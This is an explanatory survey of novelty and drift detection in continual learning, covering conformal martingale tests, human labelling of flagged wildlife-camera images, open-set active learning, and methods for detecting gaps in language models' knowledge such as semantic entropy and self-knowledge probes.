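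A system that cannot keep old images needs another solution. *Out-of-Distribution Detection in Continual Learning* examines a classifier designed to change only in the regions that new data activate. The classifier forgot little, but its detector wrongly flagged images of older classes much more often than images of recent ones. The proposed remedy is to narrow the regions in which the classifier responds to older classes. The response at distance d from a region's centre is exp(−d²/2σ²), where σ is the width. At a distance of 1, halving σ from 1 to 0.5 lowers the response from 0.61 to 0.14, so a nearby novel image resembles the old class less. Newer classes keep wider regions because narrowing all of them could make the classifier too sensitive to ordinary variation.

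When Aljundi and colleagues retrained on stored images, detection was instead best for the classes learned first. The difference probably comes from how each learner balances old classes against new ones. A single false-trigger rate for all classes would hide either problem, so engineers should check the rate for each group of classes separately.

### Betting that the data have changed

The thresholds described so far apply to one input at a time. Deciding when to retrain a model may also require testing whether the stream as a whole has changed. *Retrain or not retrain* (Vovk, Petej and colleagues, 2021) uses a conformal test martingale for this, which works like a bet that the data have changed.

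First, the system scores each new photograph and ranks it among the earlier ones. If n is the number of photographs including the new one, its p-value is

p = (number of higher scores + θ × number of equal scores) / n,

where θ is a random number between 0 and 1 that breaks ties. The new photograph always ties with itself. If 4 of 99 earlier photographs have higher novelty scores and θ is 0.5, then p = 4.5/100 = 0.045.

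The test checks whether the photographs are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally probable. If so, the new photograph is equally likely to have any rank, and p is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1.

The gambler starts with a capital of 1 and bets on small p-values. One possible bet multiplies the capital by 1.5 − p after each photograph. If p is uniform, this factor averages 1, so the game is fair and the capital is a martingale, a process whose expected next value always equals its current value. In practice, Vovk and colleagues divide the capital between betting on small values, betting on large values and not betting, because they do not know in advance which way the scores will move.

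Ville's inequality limits the probability of a false alarm:

P(capital ever reaches c) ≤ 1/c.

To see why, suppose the gambler stops on reaching 100. The bets are fair and the capital can't become negative, so the expected capital on stopping can't exceed the starting capital of 1. If the chance of ever reaching 100 were above 1%, the expected capital would exceed 0.01 × 100 = 1, which is impossible. An alarm at 100 therefore has at most a 1% chance of ever going off falsely, however long the stream continues. By contrast, a threshold for individual photographs keeps producing false triggers for as long as the camera runs.

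In the following example, fog settles in before the fourth photograph.

| Photograph | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| p | 0.62 | 0.31 | 0.88 | 0.04 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.07 |
| Factor | 0.88 | 1.19 | 0.62 | 1.46 | 1.40 | 1.48 | 1.43 |
| Capital | 0.88 | 1.05 | 0.65 | 0.95 | 1.33 | 1.96 | 2.81 |

If p stays at 0.05 from then on, each photograph multiplies the capital by 1.45. The capital passes 100 at the seventeenth photograph, which is the fourteenth taken in fog.

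The same bet would probably miss a rare new species. Ordinary photographs shrink the capital by about 4% each in the long run, because losses compound even when the capital is multiplied by 1 on average. If novel photographs have a p-value of 0.05, they must make up about 11% of the stream for the capital to grow. Smaller bets could detect a species that appears in 1% of photographs, but even the best fixed bet would need roughly 38,000 photographs. A martingale is therefore better suited to changes that affect much of the stream, such as fog or a new camera.

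### Long streams and retraining

The gradual loss of capital also delays alarms after a long quiet period. After 1,000 ordinary photographs, the gambler in the example would typically have so little left that it would take about 135 foggy photographs to raise an alarm. The CUSUM procedure avoids this delay by comparing the current capital with its lowest earlier value. With an alarm threshold of 10,000, it would raise an alarm after about 25 foggy photographs, however long the quiet period had been. The Shiryaev–Roberts procedure instead adds up the ratios of the current capital to each of its earlier values.

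These procedures don't have Ville's guarantee and will eventually raise a false alarm. With a Shiryaev–Roberts threshold of c, the average wait for a false alarm is at least c observations. Vovk and colleagues simulated an unchanged stream with c set to one million. The average wait was about 1.1 million observations, but half of the false alarms came before 780,000.

In one test, the methods monitored models that had been trained to predict the quality of white wines and were then given red ones. When the alarm was set to go off at a capital of 100, the median delay was 55 red wines for a neural network, whose accuracy suffered most from the change, and 156 for support vector regression. A score based only on the distance to the nearest training example, which needs no quality ratings, raised the alarm after 29. But such a score can also react to changes that leave the predictions accurate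 and so require no retraining.

The detector can also miss a weak change, because changed observations join the pool used for ranking and make later ones look less unusual. In some of the wine tests, the capital stopped growing as red wines came to look normal.

After retraining, the engineers have to restart the test. The new model produces different scores, so they must discard the old ranks and score a fresh calibration set with it. Its photographs must include the newly learned classes and must not come from the training set, or ordinary photographs could look strange by comparison. The engineers also reset the capital to 1, or the CUSUM or Shiryaev–Roberts statistic to zero. Each restart brings a new chance of a false alarm. If the runs after ten retrainings each have at most a 1% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one across all ten is at most 10%.

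Vovk and colleagues leave open how to choose the data for retraining. They suggest, as one possibility, running a martingale backwards from the most recent observations and adding no older data once it detects a change.

### WATCH: mild and harmful shifts

*WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) aims to avoid alarms for changes that a model can handle. Its example is a system that predicts a patient's risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. If more young adults arrive, the predictions may remain reliable because the training data included many such patients and their risk is easier to predict. If the patients are much older than those in the training data, or a new microbe is especially dangerous to children, the system may need retraining.

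WATCH runs two martingales. One uses only the inputs and scores each by its distance from earlier inputs. When it detects a shift, WATCH trains a classifier to distinguish old inputs from new ones, and uses the classifier to estimate how much more common each kind of input has become. The main martingale, which compares predictions with true outcomes, then weights the calibration examples in proportion to these estimates.

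Suppose the forest camera's calibration set has 80 daytime and 20 night photographs, but 80% of new photographs are taken at night. Each daytime photograph gets a weight of 0.25 and each night photograph a weight of 4. If 2 daytime and 8 night photographs have higher scores than a new one, the ordinary p-value is about 10/100 = 0.10. The weighted value is about (2 × 0.25 + 8 × 4)/100 = 0.33, which is much weaker evidence of a problem.

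Comparing the two martingales suggests what kind of change has occurred.

| Input martingale | Main martingale | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| Detects a shift | No alarm | A mild covariate shift that reweighting can handle |
| Detects a shift | Alarm | A covariate shift too extreme for reweighting |
| No shift detected | Alarm | A concept shift: the right answers for the same inputs have changed |

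In a test on medical spending data, the inputs shifted after 500 observations without making the model's prediction intervals less reliable. An ordinary martingale raised an alarm, while WATCH narrowed the intervals and raised none. On CIFAR-10, slightly brightened images set off the ordinary martingale but not WATCH. WATCH raised an alarm when the brightening was severe and only 30% of the images remained unaltered.

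Prinster and colleagues compared how quickly WATCH and a method that tracks prediction errors directly detect harmful concept shifts, with a 1% limit on false alarms for both. On three data sets, WATCH took an average of 116, 190 and 173 observations to detect the shift, while the other method took 537, 603 and 803. Ordinary martingales were about as fast as WATCH, so its advantage over them is that it avoids unnecessary alarms.

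The false-alarm guarantee requires correct weights. It also requires that, given the set of past observations, their order does not affect the next observation. Early versions of the paper omitted this second condition. Prinster and colleagues later found a counterexample with three observations and corrected the theorem. They note that the condition holds for the covariate shifts they tested, so the experimental results remain valid.

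WATCH has no separate diagnosis for a new class. If many raccoon dogs appeared, both martingales would probably react, and WATCH would report an extreme covariate shift without identifying which photographs to learn from. The main martingale also needs true outcomes. A hospital usually finds out which patients developed sepsis, but a photograph from the forest camera gets a true label only when somebody looks at it.

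## Asking people about flagged inputs: wildlife cameras and open-set active learning

Labelling photographs takes people's time, so a system that requests labels has to select which inputs to send. Systems that generate their own labels avoid this work but learn worse classes, as the open-world recognition tests showed. Miao, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Iterative Human and Automated Identification of Wildlife Images*, combined the two approaches in a real version of the forest camera. People label the photographs on which the model has low confidence, and the model labels the rest.

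### The cameras in Gorongosa

The photographs came from 60 motion-triggered cameras in Gorongosa National Park, Mozambique. The researchers sorted about 630,000 of them into 55 categories, mostly animals but also "fire" and empty frames. Baboons, warthogs and waterbuck account for over 60% of the animal images, while only 22 images show pangolins.

To imitate two seasons of data, Miao and colleagues randomly split the photographs into two groups. The first contained 26 categories, and the second contained the same 26 plus 15 new ones. They trained a classifier on the first group, then fine-tuned it to separate known from unknown images by their energy, using 14 further categories as examples of unknown things. The loss they added was

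L = average of max(0, E(known) − m₁)² + average of max(0, m₂ − E(unknown))².

A known image adds to the loss only if its energy is above m₁, and an unknown image only if its energy is below m₂. With m₁ = −12 and m₂ = −6, a known image at −10 adds 4, one at −13 adds nothing, and an unknown image at −9 adds 9.

The classifier then sorted the second group. People labelled every photograph with an energy above the threshold, and the others kept the model's answer as a "pseudo-label". The researchers retrained the model on both kinds of label in three passes. Before the second and third passes, the best model so far updated the pseudo-labels. Another component helped with rare species by reusing features learned from common ones. After retraining, the researchers repeated the energy fine-tuning and set a new threshold.

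People had to label 21.3% of the second group, and 92.4% of the model's labels for the rest were correct. The model's accuracy averaged over the 41 categories was 77.2%, compared with 75.8% for an ordinary classifier retrained with human labels for every photograph. On the 15 new categories, the model averaged 68.1% and the ordinary classifier 63.9%.

These averages give every category equal weight, which hides a loss on common animals. Accuracy fell from 88.8% to 82.4% for waterbuck and from 84.5% to 72.3% for bushbuck, but rose from 38% to 52% for banded mongooses and from 45% to 60% for servals. When each category is weighted by its number of training photographs, the new system was 5 to 6 points less accurate than the fully labelled one. The ordinary classifier also lacked the component for rare species, so the comparison doesn't show that fewer human labels are enough on their own.

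### What the people were shown

Most of the photographs that people labelled showed familiar animals. The paper's counts for each species add up to about 23,200 flagged photographs, of which about 1,400, or 6%, belonged to new categories. The purity formula gives a low share here because fewer than 2% of all the photographs showed something new, and the system flagged 76% of those but also 21% of the familiar ones. Labelling the familiar animals may still have been useful, because a model can learn a lot from photographs that are hard for it to classify, such as one of an antelope in the dark.

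Miao and colleagues also report a detection rate of 90.1%, but this was measured on other photographs of the 14 categories used in fine-tuning. The 76% rate on new categories is a better guide to performance in later use. The other 24%, roughly 460 photographs, kept the label of a known category. In total, about 6,300 of the accepted labels were wrong.

The researchers then ran the system on 623,333 new photographs from the same park, and it again accepted 78.7% of its own answers. Two experts checked a random 1,000 of the accepted answers and found 88.6% correct, which implies about 56,000 wrong labels among the 490,000 accepted. Such spot checks can also reveal novel inputs that the system failed to flag. The system flagged 20 of 24 photographs of African wild dogs and 4 of 5 of leopards, two species it had never seen.

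### A budget of 100 queries

Active learning means choosing which inputs people should label, usually within a fixed budget. Standard methods choose inputs that the classifier is uncertain about or that differ from those already labelled. Gorongosa's ecologists had a use for nearly every label, but many projects need only certain classes. Their unlabelled data can contain many irrelevant inputs. The classifier is often uncertain about these too, so they may use up most of the labelling budget.

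Open-set active learning tries to avoid this waste. Unlike the systems described so far, it uses a high novelty score to keep an input away from the annotators. In *Meta-Query-Net*, Park, Shin and colleagues (2022) call the share of queries that belong to the known classes "purity". Earlier, "purity" meant the share of an open-world learner's flagged set that is novel, so "relevance" is a clearer name here.

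Suppose the owner of the forest camera wants a better classifier for the four original species and can afford 100 queries, but the camera also photographs cows, dogs and hikers. A query is most useful when it corrects the classifier, so the following table counts the relevant photographs that the classifier would have got wrong. In this invented example, the classifier misclassifies 40% of easy photographs and 60% of hard ones at first, and 5% and 50% later.

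| How the system chooses | Relevant photographs among 100 | Corrections, early | Corrections, later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most uncertain | 40, all hard | 24 | 20 |
| Most probably relevant | 95, all easy | 38 | 5 |
| A mix of both | 35 easy, 35 hard | 35 | 19 |

Choosing by relevance works best at first, when even easy photographs teach the classifier something. Later it wastes most of the labelling effort on photographs that the classifier already gets right. Park and colleagues observed the same change in experiments on ImageNet, where a method that favoured relevance led in early rounds but one that favoured informative images eventually overtook it. The change tended to come later when more of the images were irrelevant.

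The result also depends on how long it takes to reject an irrelevant photograph. If a person can recognize a cow and move on in a fifth of the time needed to label a fox, the time needed for 100 full labels is enough to review about 192 uncertain photographs, including 77 relevant ones. That gives 46 corrections early on and 38 later, more than either alternative at both stages. Filtering out irrelevant inputs therefore matters most when rejecting one takes about as long as labelling a relevant one.

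### How LfOSA and MQ-Net choose

*Active Learning for Open-set Annotation* (Ning, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) introduced LfOSA and presented it as the first active-learning method for this problem. LfOSA chooses images by relevance. It trains a classifier on relevant images only, and a detector with an extra "unknown" output on both relevant images and those that annotators rejected. Queries that return irrelevant images therefore still improve later choices.

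LfOSA sorts the unlabelled images by the detector's predicted class and drops those predicted as "unknown". For each class, it takes the largest output for every image and fits two normal distributions to these values. It assumes that the distribution with the higher mean contains the relevant images. Suppose the means are 10 and 4, both standard deviations are 2, and the two distributions have equal weight. An image with a largest output of 8 then has a probability of relevance of

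exp(−0.5) / (exp(−0.5) + exp(−2)) = 0.82.

The images with the highest probabilities go to the annotators.

Ning and colleagues tested LfOSA with 1,500 queries per round and measured the share of all relevant images that it found. On CIFAR-10, this share was on average 68.8 percentage points higher than with random selection when two of the ten classes were relevant, and 35.7 points higher when four were. The corresponding leads on CIFAR-100 were 34.3 and 20.5 points. In the two-class CIFAR-10 test, only 20% of the queries in the tenth round were relevant. No method could have done much better by then, because the pool started with about 9,900 relevant images, enough for fewer than seven full rounds.

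Because LfOSA picks the images it is surest about, it is likely to favour easy ones. Park and colleagues found that two other methods that always put relevance first were often worse than ordinary active learning. Their system, MQ-Net, uses the annotators' previous answers to learn how to balance relevance against how much the classifier could learn from an image. It gives each relevant image a value equal to the classifier's loss, which measures how badly the classifier did on that image, and gives irrelevant images a value of zero.

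For example, if the classifier gives a fox in deep shade a fox probability of 0.1, the image's value is −log 0.1 = 2.3. A clear fox with a probability of 0.95 has a value of 0.05, and a cow has a value of 0. A small network receives two numbers for each image, one for probable relevance and one for informativeness, and learns to rank the shaded fox first and the cow last. It then ranks the unlabelled images to select the next queries. The researchers keep the network's weights non-negative, so an image that scores higher on both numbers can never rank below one that scores lower on both.

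Park and colleagues report accuracy improvements of up to 20.14% over earlier methods in tests where 10% to 60% of the images were irrelevant. The gain in a typical project should be smaller.

Some later methods deliberately ask people to label some inputs that are probably irrelevant. PAL does this with images because the labels improve both the classifier and the detector, according to *LEGO-Learn* (2024), a paper on choosing what to label in graph data. According to the same paper, these image methods assume that examples are independent. The cameras in Gorongosa took two photographs each time an animal triggered them, so two queries could easily yield almost the same information.

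### Keeping missed novelties below a limit

Active learning uses people's time efficiently but does not guarantee how many novel inputs the detector will catch. In *Taming False Positives in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Human Feedback* (2024), Vishwakarma, Lin and Vinayak use people's answers to provide such a guarantee. Their main example is brain scans, where misdiagnosing an unfamiliar disease as a familiar one is worse than sending an ordinary scan to a doctor.

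The method treats familiar inputs as the positive class, so a "false positive" is a novel input that passes as familiar. A limit of α = 5% means that this may happen to at most 5% of novel inputs. The method doesn't limit how many familiar inputs are flagged as novel, and these false triggers add to the doctors' work.

The system gives each input a score that is higher for more familiar inputs. A person examines every input with a score at or below the threshold λ. The model handles inputs above it, but a person still spot-checks a random fraction p of them. The estimated miss rate for any possible threshold is

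FPR(λ) = (1/N) Σ Z_u(λ),

where the sum runs over novel inputs and N is their number. Z_u is 0 if the score of input u is at or below λ. If the score is above λ, Z_u is 1 for an input that the system flagged when it arrived and 1/p for one found in a spot check. A novel input that passed without a check counts as 0.

Suppose p is 0.2, and people have found 190 novel inputs among the flagged ones and 2 in spot checks. Each of those 2 represents five misses, so the estimate is 10 misses among 200 novel inputs, or 5%. In practice, the system can't count the novel inputs that nobody checked, so it divides by the 192 known ones and gets 5.2%. This is a slight overestimate, which is safer than an underestimate.

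The system then chooses the lowest threshold at which the estimate plus a safety margin ψ is no more than α, because a lower threshold sends fewer inputs to people. The margin shrinks roughly as 1/√N, and it has to hold for every threshold at every moment because the system keeps choosing new thresholds from the same growing data. At first the margin exceeds α, so people examine everything.

Vishwakarma and colleagues prove that, once people have seen enough novel inputs, the true miss rate stays at or below α from then on with probability at least 1 − δ. The proof assumes that inputs are independent, that their distributions do not change, and that extreme scores are rare. The paired photographs from Gorongosa would violate the independence assumption.

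The initial period can be long when novelty is rare. In simulations with a 5% limit, people had to label each of the first 1,770 inputs when 20% were novel, and each of the first 14,167 when 2.5% were. Both figures correspond to about 354 novel inputs. If 1% of the forest camera's photographs showed new species, people would have to label about 35,400 photographs before the model could handle any by itself.

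People would also still have many inputs to review afterwards. In the main simulation, 20% of inputs were novel and the spot-check rate was 0.2. Even with the best possible threshold, people would see about 42% of all inputs, including about 14% from spot checks. Checking fewer inputs would reduce this work but widen the safety margin.

The method kept the miss rate at or below 5% in tests on steady data, including images. But the researchers set δ to 0.2, which allows a 20% chance that the guarantee fails. They also used a narrower safety margin than the one in the proof and calibrated it by simulation, so the formal guarantee does not cover the version that did best.

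Changes in the familiar inputs or in the share of novel ones don't alter the miss rate, but new kinds of novel input can. The system can estimate the rate from a window of recent novel inputs, raise an alarm when the estimate minus the margin exceeds α, and then restart by sending everything to people. Before the alarm, the miss rate may exceed the limit. With a shorter window, the system detects the change sooner, but the margin is wider, so people have more work. Model updates also change the scores, so a system that keeps learning would have to restart after each update and, in similar conditions, would need about 350 more novel inputs each time.

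### Wrong and late answers

The guarantee and the methods for choosing queries treat people's answers as correct. The labels in Gorongosa came from trained volunteers, who made mistakes. Experts reviewed cases where the model's confident prediction differed from the volunteers' label, and they mostly found the model correct. In one case, volunteers had labeled an image "warthog" when it contained only a vervet monkey. Projects often show each image to between 5 and 20 volunteers, whose combined answer matches that of experts about 97% of the time, according to Miao and colleagues.

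If a person mistakes a raccoon dog for a fox, the estimated miss rate leaves out that miss. Suppose 1,000 novel photographs have arrived and the detector has passed 50 as familiar. Spot checks at p = 0.2 would cover about 10 of these. If the checker fails to recognize 4 of them, the estimated miss rate is 3% instead of 5%. The system could then lower its threshold until the estimate reached 5%, when the true rate would be about 8%. Such errors are likely because the photographs that fool the detector may also fool people.

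Mistaking familiar animals for new ones mainly creates extra work. If 100 of 10,000 photographs show new species, and people wrongly call 1% of the other 9,900 new, then 99 of the 199 photographs labelled as new show familiar animals with ordinary scores. The estimated miss rate stays at or below 5% only if at most about 10 of the 199 score above the threshold. The system would therefore have to send people about 90% of all familiar photographs, even if the detector separated the real new species perfectly.

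Late answers matter less while the stream is steady, because they only keep the threshold strict for longer. If the system starts missing a new kind of input, a delay prolongs the period in which it misses too many. Miao and colleagues estimate that one expert needs about 200 working days to label a million images. At that rate, labeling the 133,000 images flagged in the later Gorongosa data would take 27 days, compared with 125 for the full set. The true saving is probably smaller because the flagged images are harder to identify.

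### How much feedback improved learning

Correct labels don't always improve a model much. *Human Activity Recognition in an Open World* (Prijatelj, Grieggs and colleagues, 2022) tested this with videos of human activities. The systems first learned 409 activities, and 309 more appeared over ten stages. At each stage, a system classified the new videos and ranked them by priority for labeling. It then received correct labels for none, half or all of the training videos.

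A classifier that received every label did only slightly better than one that received no labels after the first stage. This was probably because the researchers trained the network that turned videos into features on the original activities and then froze it. The labels could change only the classifier on top, which could not recover information that the features lacked. Performance declined over the stages even with every label.

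A second type of learner, which clustered the features, sometimes did better on test videos when given half the labels than when given all of them. Prijatelj and colleagues found that it overfitted its training data. When given all the labels, it also classified nearly all videos as known, which can look like good novelty detection. The first new test batch had 1,128 known videos and 179 novel ones, so a system that never flagged anything would be 86% accurate.

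The study also measured how quickly a system noticed new activities. The score is the harmonic mean of two fractions: the share of videos that pass between the first novel one and the first detection, and the share of novel videos that arrive in that time. Lower scores are better. For example, fractions of 0.20 and 0.25 give a score of 2/(5 + 4) = 0.22. The clustering learner without feedback reacted fastest, but possibly only because it tended to answer "unknown".

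Tematelewo (2024), in *Integrated Novelty Detection Systems*, describes a visual novelty test based on wildlife photographs from the Serengeti in Tanzania. A trial might introduce new species, new activities, new combinations of familiar ones, or new conditions such as night or fog. The system sees 500 ordinary photographs, then 1,500 that may include novelty, then 1,000 test photographs.

The system compares the novelty scores of its 40 most recent photographs with those of the first 300. If the difference is large enough, it raises an alarm and starts requesting labels for the 5 most novel photographs in every 10, up to 750 in total. The labels come from volunteers and apply to the whole image. The system learns from them only once, after it has processed all 1,500 photographs, because more frequent updates would take too much computing time.

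The table compares this system with one that ignores novelty and never asks people about inputs. It gives F1 scores (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) for novel categories or conditions in the final test, averaged over species or, in the two activity trials, over activities.

| What was new | Labels requested | F1 without feedback system | F1 with feedback system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Species | 720 | 0.05 | 0.07 |
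| Combinations of species | 735 | 0.46 | 0.60 |
| Activities | 735 | 0.17 | 0.19 |
| Combinations of activities | 0 | 0.68 | 0.70 |
| Night | 740 | 0.29 | 0.32 |
| Fog | 745 | 0.77 | 0.78 |

Even after 720 answers, the system hardly recognized new species. Tematelewo attributes this to a complete failure on the rare species, although the update gave them extra weight. The system missed the new combinations of activities entirely and requested no labels, yet its score rose by 0.02. That gain must come from how it combines predictions, so gains of similar size elsewhere may not come from feedback either. When the researchers gave the system perfect detection and 750 labels in this trial, the score rose to 0.74.

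In the trial without novelty, a false alarm led the system to request 570 labels. It scored 0.88 for recognizing activities, compared with 0.95 for the system that never asked for labels. The update may have caused the lower score, because the two systems scored the same on known activities in the trial where no alarm occurred.

Tematelewo suggests using a few queries to check whether an alarm is real. For instance, if at least 20% of the photographs queried after a real change are novel, the chance that 20 independent queries all show familiar things is at most 0.8²⁰, or about 1%. Stopping after 20 such answers would have saved 550 of the 570 labels.

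## Detecting what a language model does not know

An animal was novel to the wildlife classifiers if its species was not on their list, but a language model has no such list. Developers train it on much of the public web and often don't publish exactly what they used. Almost every question a user types is a new string of words, but the training data may have covered its subject thousands of times. *Detecting Pretraining Data in Large Language Models from a Free-Energy Perspective* (2026) points out that a text outside the training data may still overlap heavily with texts in it, while a paraphrased training text no longer matches the original.

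"Out of distribution" is an awkward description of a question or a document. For a system that keeps learning, it matters more whether the model knows the relevant fact. A wrong answer can have several causes.

### Five kinds of apparent ignorance

Suppose a model's training data end in March 2026. In September, a small town elects Novak as mayor in place of Keller.

| Case | Example | Useful response |
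|---|---|---|
| Never learned | Who won the September election? | Look up the answer or train on it. |
| Learned but poorly recalled | Who was mayor in 1987? The model can complete the sentence in the original article but gets the bare question wrong. | Let the model reason for longer, or train it to recall the fact. |
| Contradicts what the model holds | Who is mayor now? The model answers "Keller", and a news report names Novak. | Check the report, then replace the old fact. |
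| No answer exists | Who will be mayor in 2050? | Say that nobody knows. |
| Known content in unfamiliar wording | Who wore the mayoral chain in 2020? | Answer as usual. |

Some of these cases resemble ones from image classification. Unfamiliar wording is a kind of covariate shift, and the change of mayor is a concept shift, because the right answer to the same question has changed. A poorly recalled fact is like the "forgotten" images that detectors could hardly distinguish from images of new classes.

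### Stored facts that a model fails to recall

Poor recall now causes more wrong answers than missing facts do, at least for facts in Wikipedia. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 such facts in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*. To check whether a model had stored a fact, they gave it the original passage up to the point where the answer appears, then asked it to complete the sentence or answer a question about it. They counted the fact as stored if, out of eight attempts, more than half of the gradable answers to either task were right. A fact counted as known only if it passed the same test on four questions without the passage, two asked in the original direction and two in reverse.

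GPT-5 and Gemini-3-Pro had stored 95% to 98% of the facts, but failed to recall about a quarter to a third of them when they answered without reasoning first. Rare facts were the hardest to recall. Gemini-3-Pro had stored 94.5% of the facts from rarely viewed pages and 99.5% of those from popular ones, but recalled only 63.3% of the stored rare facts, compared with 84.6% of the popular ones. Rewording a question had no significant effect in any of 104 statistical tests, so unfamiliar wording seldom seems to cause errors. But reversing the question lowered GPT-5's recall from 82.9% to 74%.

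These results mean that a good error detector can be a poor novelty detector. Suppose a model has stored 960 of 1,000 facts but gets 300 wrong, 40 because it never stored them and 260 because it fails to recall them. A perfect error detector would flag all 300, but only 13% of those would be new to the model.

Letting a model reason before it answers helps to separate stored facts that it failed to recall from facts that it did not store. In models built for such reasoning, it recovered 40% to 65% of the first group but only 5% to 20% of the second. With rates of 50% and 10%, the flagged set in the example would shrink to 130 stored and 36 missing facts, raising the share of missing facts to 22%. Calderon and colleagues chose facts that do not change over time. For questions about events after training ended, far more of the errors would come from missing facts.

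### Agreement among sampled answers

A language model picks each word at random according to the probabilities it computes, so the same question can produce different answers. If the answers disagree, the model may be guessing. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, turned this idea into a score with three steps:

1. Sample several answers to the question. They used ten.
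2. Group the answers by meaning. Two answers go together if each implies the other in the context of the question, which another language model judges.
3. Compute the entropy of the groups, a measure of how widely the answers are spread among them.

In the simplest version, with M answers and n_c of them in group c, the score is

SE = −Σ_c (n_c / M) ln(n_c / M).

Suppose ten answers about the September election name Lind four times, Novak three times, Okafor twice and Reyes once. Then

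SE = −(0.4 ln 0.4 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.2 ln 0.2 + 0.1 ln 0.1) = 1.28.

The score would be 0 if all ten answers meant the same thing and 2.30 if all ten differed. Without grouping by meaning, "Lind", "Lind won" and "The winner was Lind" would count as three different answers.

The next table compares this result with other sets of ten answers that the model might give.

| Question | Ten answers | SE | Actual situation |
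|---|---|---|---|
| Who won in September? | 4 Lind, 3 Novak, 2 Okafor, 1 Reyes | 1.28 | Never learned |
| Who is mayor now? | 10 Keller | 0 | Out of date |
| Who won in September? | 10 "I don't know" | 0 | Never learned |
| Who was mayor in 1987? | 7 right, 3 wrong | 0.61 | Learned but poorly recalled |
| When was the 2021 election? | 6 "12 September 2021", 4 "in 2021" | 0.67 | Known |
| Who will be mayor in 2050? | 2 each for five names | 1.61 | No answer exists |

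A threshold of 0.5 would flag four of the six, and only one of those is a fact the model needs to learn. It would miss the outdated mayor and, unless the system treats refusals separately, the ten honest answers of "I don't know". Farquhar and colleagues report a real case similar to the false trigger on the date. Their method flagged a correct answer about the launch of a television service because some samples gave the full date and others only the year.

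In tests on six models from the LLaMA 2, Falcon and Mistral families, semantic entropy distinguished wrong answers from right ones with an average AUROC of 79.0%, compared with 69.1% for entropy computed without grouping answers by meaning. The tests used five sets of questions about trivia, general knowledge, life sciences and arithmetic. A classifier trained on the model's internal values reached 68.7%, and it did worse when the test questions differed from its training questions.

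The test counted errors of every kind, so 79.0% is not the detection rate for missing facts. Farquhar and colleagues also excluded a set of deliberately unanswerable questions, reasoning that these cause mistakes but not arbitrary answers. The test therefore doesn't measure how the method handles such questions.

### A model's own estimate that it knows

Instead of comparing answers, one can train a model to predict whether it will answer correctly. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, did this with a model of 52 billion parameters. They sampled 30 answers to each trivia question and checked them against the answer key. They then added an extra output to the network, called P(IK) for "probability that I know", and trained it to predict the share f of correct answers. For a prediction p, the loss is

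L = −f log p − (1 − f) log(1 − p),

which is lowest at p = f. If 20 of the 30 answers are right, the best prediction is 0.67. After training, the network produces this estimate from the question alone, without sampling any answers.

The table shows how well P(IK) separated questions the model usually answered correctly from the rest (AUROC, in percent). The second version was trained on the first four tasks listed.

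| Task | Trained on trivia only | Trained on four tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 86.4 | 87.3 |
| Arithmetic | 92.8 | 98.7 |
| Completing a story (LAMBADA) | 60.6 | 85.3 |
| Writing Python functions | 68.7 | 88.1 |
| Mathematical word problems (GSM8K) | 62.4 | 75.2 |

The estimate is unreliable on unfamiliar kinds of questions. Training on trivia alone made it low for almost every LAMBADA passage, which would trigger learning in many cases where it wasn't needed. Training on more tasks made it too high on GSM8K, which would leave gaps in knowledge undetected.

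P(IK) also doesn't distinguish a missing fact from a poorly recalled one, since both produce few correct answers. It will probably fail to flag outdated facts too. "Keller" was always correct before the election, so training would have produced a high estimate for questions about the current mayor, and the election does not change the network's weights. The estimate does change when relevant documents are supplied with the question.

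Kadavath and colleagues tested a related score, P(True), which needs no extra output. The prompt includes a proposed answer, ideally alongside several of the model's other samples, and P(True) is the probability the model gives to the label "True". The researchers also replaced one option in multiple-choice questions with "none of the above". The model chose this option too rarely, even with worked examples in the prompt, and its accuracy fell sharply. This suggests its self-assessment may also be weak on questions with no valid answer.

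### Errors that repeat in every sample

The ten answers of "Keller" illustrate a wider problem. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) sampled 15 answers to each of many trivia and science questions and compared them with the model's default answer. They called an error self-consistent if all 16 answers had the same wrong meaning. In the Qwen and Llama families, larger models made far fewer errors that varied between samples than smaller models did, but about the same number of self-consistent errors or slightly more.

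They then measured how well several methods separate each kind of error from correct answers. The table gives the range of AUROC, in percent, across four models and two question sets. A "probe" is a small network trained on labelled examples to predict errors from a model's internal values.

| Method | Errors that vary | Self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 82–92 | 36–54 |
| P(True) | 67–85 | 53–75 |
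| Probe | 86–96 | 75–86 |
| Probe combined with a second model | 89–98 | 81–93 |

Semantic entropy often did worse than guessing on self-consistent errors, because these errors get a very low score while some correct answers vary and score higher. Farquhar had said in a University of Oxford (2024) announcement that the method won't catch consistent mistakes.

Adding a second model helps because models tend to make different self-consistent errors. Of the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B made such an error, Llama3.1-70B consistently made the same one on only 9.6%. A second model probably wouldn't help with the election unless it were newer or had access to the news, since any model trained before September is likely to name Keller.

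### Features that respond to known names

Some of a model's internal values respond specifically to whether it recognizes a name. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) looked for them with sparse autoencoders, which break down a model's internal values into many features, only a few of which are active at once. They asked Gemma 2 models about nearly 35,000 basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted an entity as known if the model got at least two of its attributes right and unknown if the model got all of them wrong. Discarding the rest removed many borderline cases.

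For each feature, they computed

s = (share of unknown entities on which it is active) − (share of known entities on which it is active).

They then chose as the "unknown" feature the one whose lowest score across the four entity types was highest. They picked a "known" feature the same way, with the terms reversed. The "unknown" feature was active on the invented player Wilson Brown and inactive on LeBron James.

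The features also affect behaviour. When the researchers strengthened the "unknown" feature, the 2-billion-parameter chat model declined to answer almost every question about unknown entities. Strengthening the "known" feature could make the model invent facts about Wilson Brown. The "unknown" feature reduces attention to the name in later parts of the network, so they retrieve fewer facts about it. The features' activity had almost no correlation with how predictable a word was, so rare words alone do not explain the result.

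As a test on new material, Ferrando and colleagues used 283 song titles released after the models' training data ended.

| Model | "Unknown" feature active, % | "Known" feature active, % |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 53 | 6 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 55 | 22 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 76 | 13.4 |
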